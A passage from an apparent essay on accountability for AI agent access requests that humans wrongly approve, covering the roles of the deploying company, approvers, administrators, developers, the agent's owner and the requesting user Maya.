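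### Who should answer for a wrong approval

An agent may make an honest, accurate request that somebody wrongly approves. The user, the approver, the company that deployed the agent and the developer that built it could then all be asked to answer for the approval.

The company should be the one answerable to outsiders. If its customers' figures leak, the customers can't tell whether a tired manager or a badly designed screen was at fault, and they had no say in either. The company chose to use an agent and wrote the rules for approving its requests. If the vendor's product was defective, the company can pursue the vendor itself.

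Inside the company, the approver should answer for her decision if she had the authority to make it, accurate information, and enough time to read that information. If the head of sales received one clear request for the full customer list and approved it without thinking, the mistake is hers, but if it was her fortieth request that evening, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided to send her so many. The administrator should answer for approving something outside his job, as he would if Maya had asked him in person. Whoever set up the approval system bears more responsibility, because it let someone without the authority approve the request and would have let the next administrator do the same.

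There's a decent case for holding developers more responsible, because a developer sees the same mistake at hundreds of companies and can fix it for all of them at once, often with less effort than any customer could. This applies when a developer's agent describes individual orders as "sales data", or when its product can't send a request to the owner of the data. The case is weak when an accurate request went to the wrong person, since the developer can't know who at Maya's company may release sales figures.

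When responsibility is divided like this, everyone may point to someone else, as they did on Wednesday. The agent's owner should therefore give the first account, whoever turns out to be at fault. She has to find out what happened, stop the access and tell the head of sales. That doesn't mean she should take the blame or pay for the damage. A company that punishes owners for other people's mistakes will soon have trouble finding people willing to be owners.

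Maya has the least to answer for, because she asked for an ordinary review and had no part in the approval. Her position changes on Tuesday morning, when she opens the review and finds every customer's yearly spending, which she knows she isn't allowed to see. If she forwards the review without asking where those figures came from, she shares the responsibility for what happens to them next.
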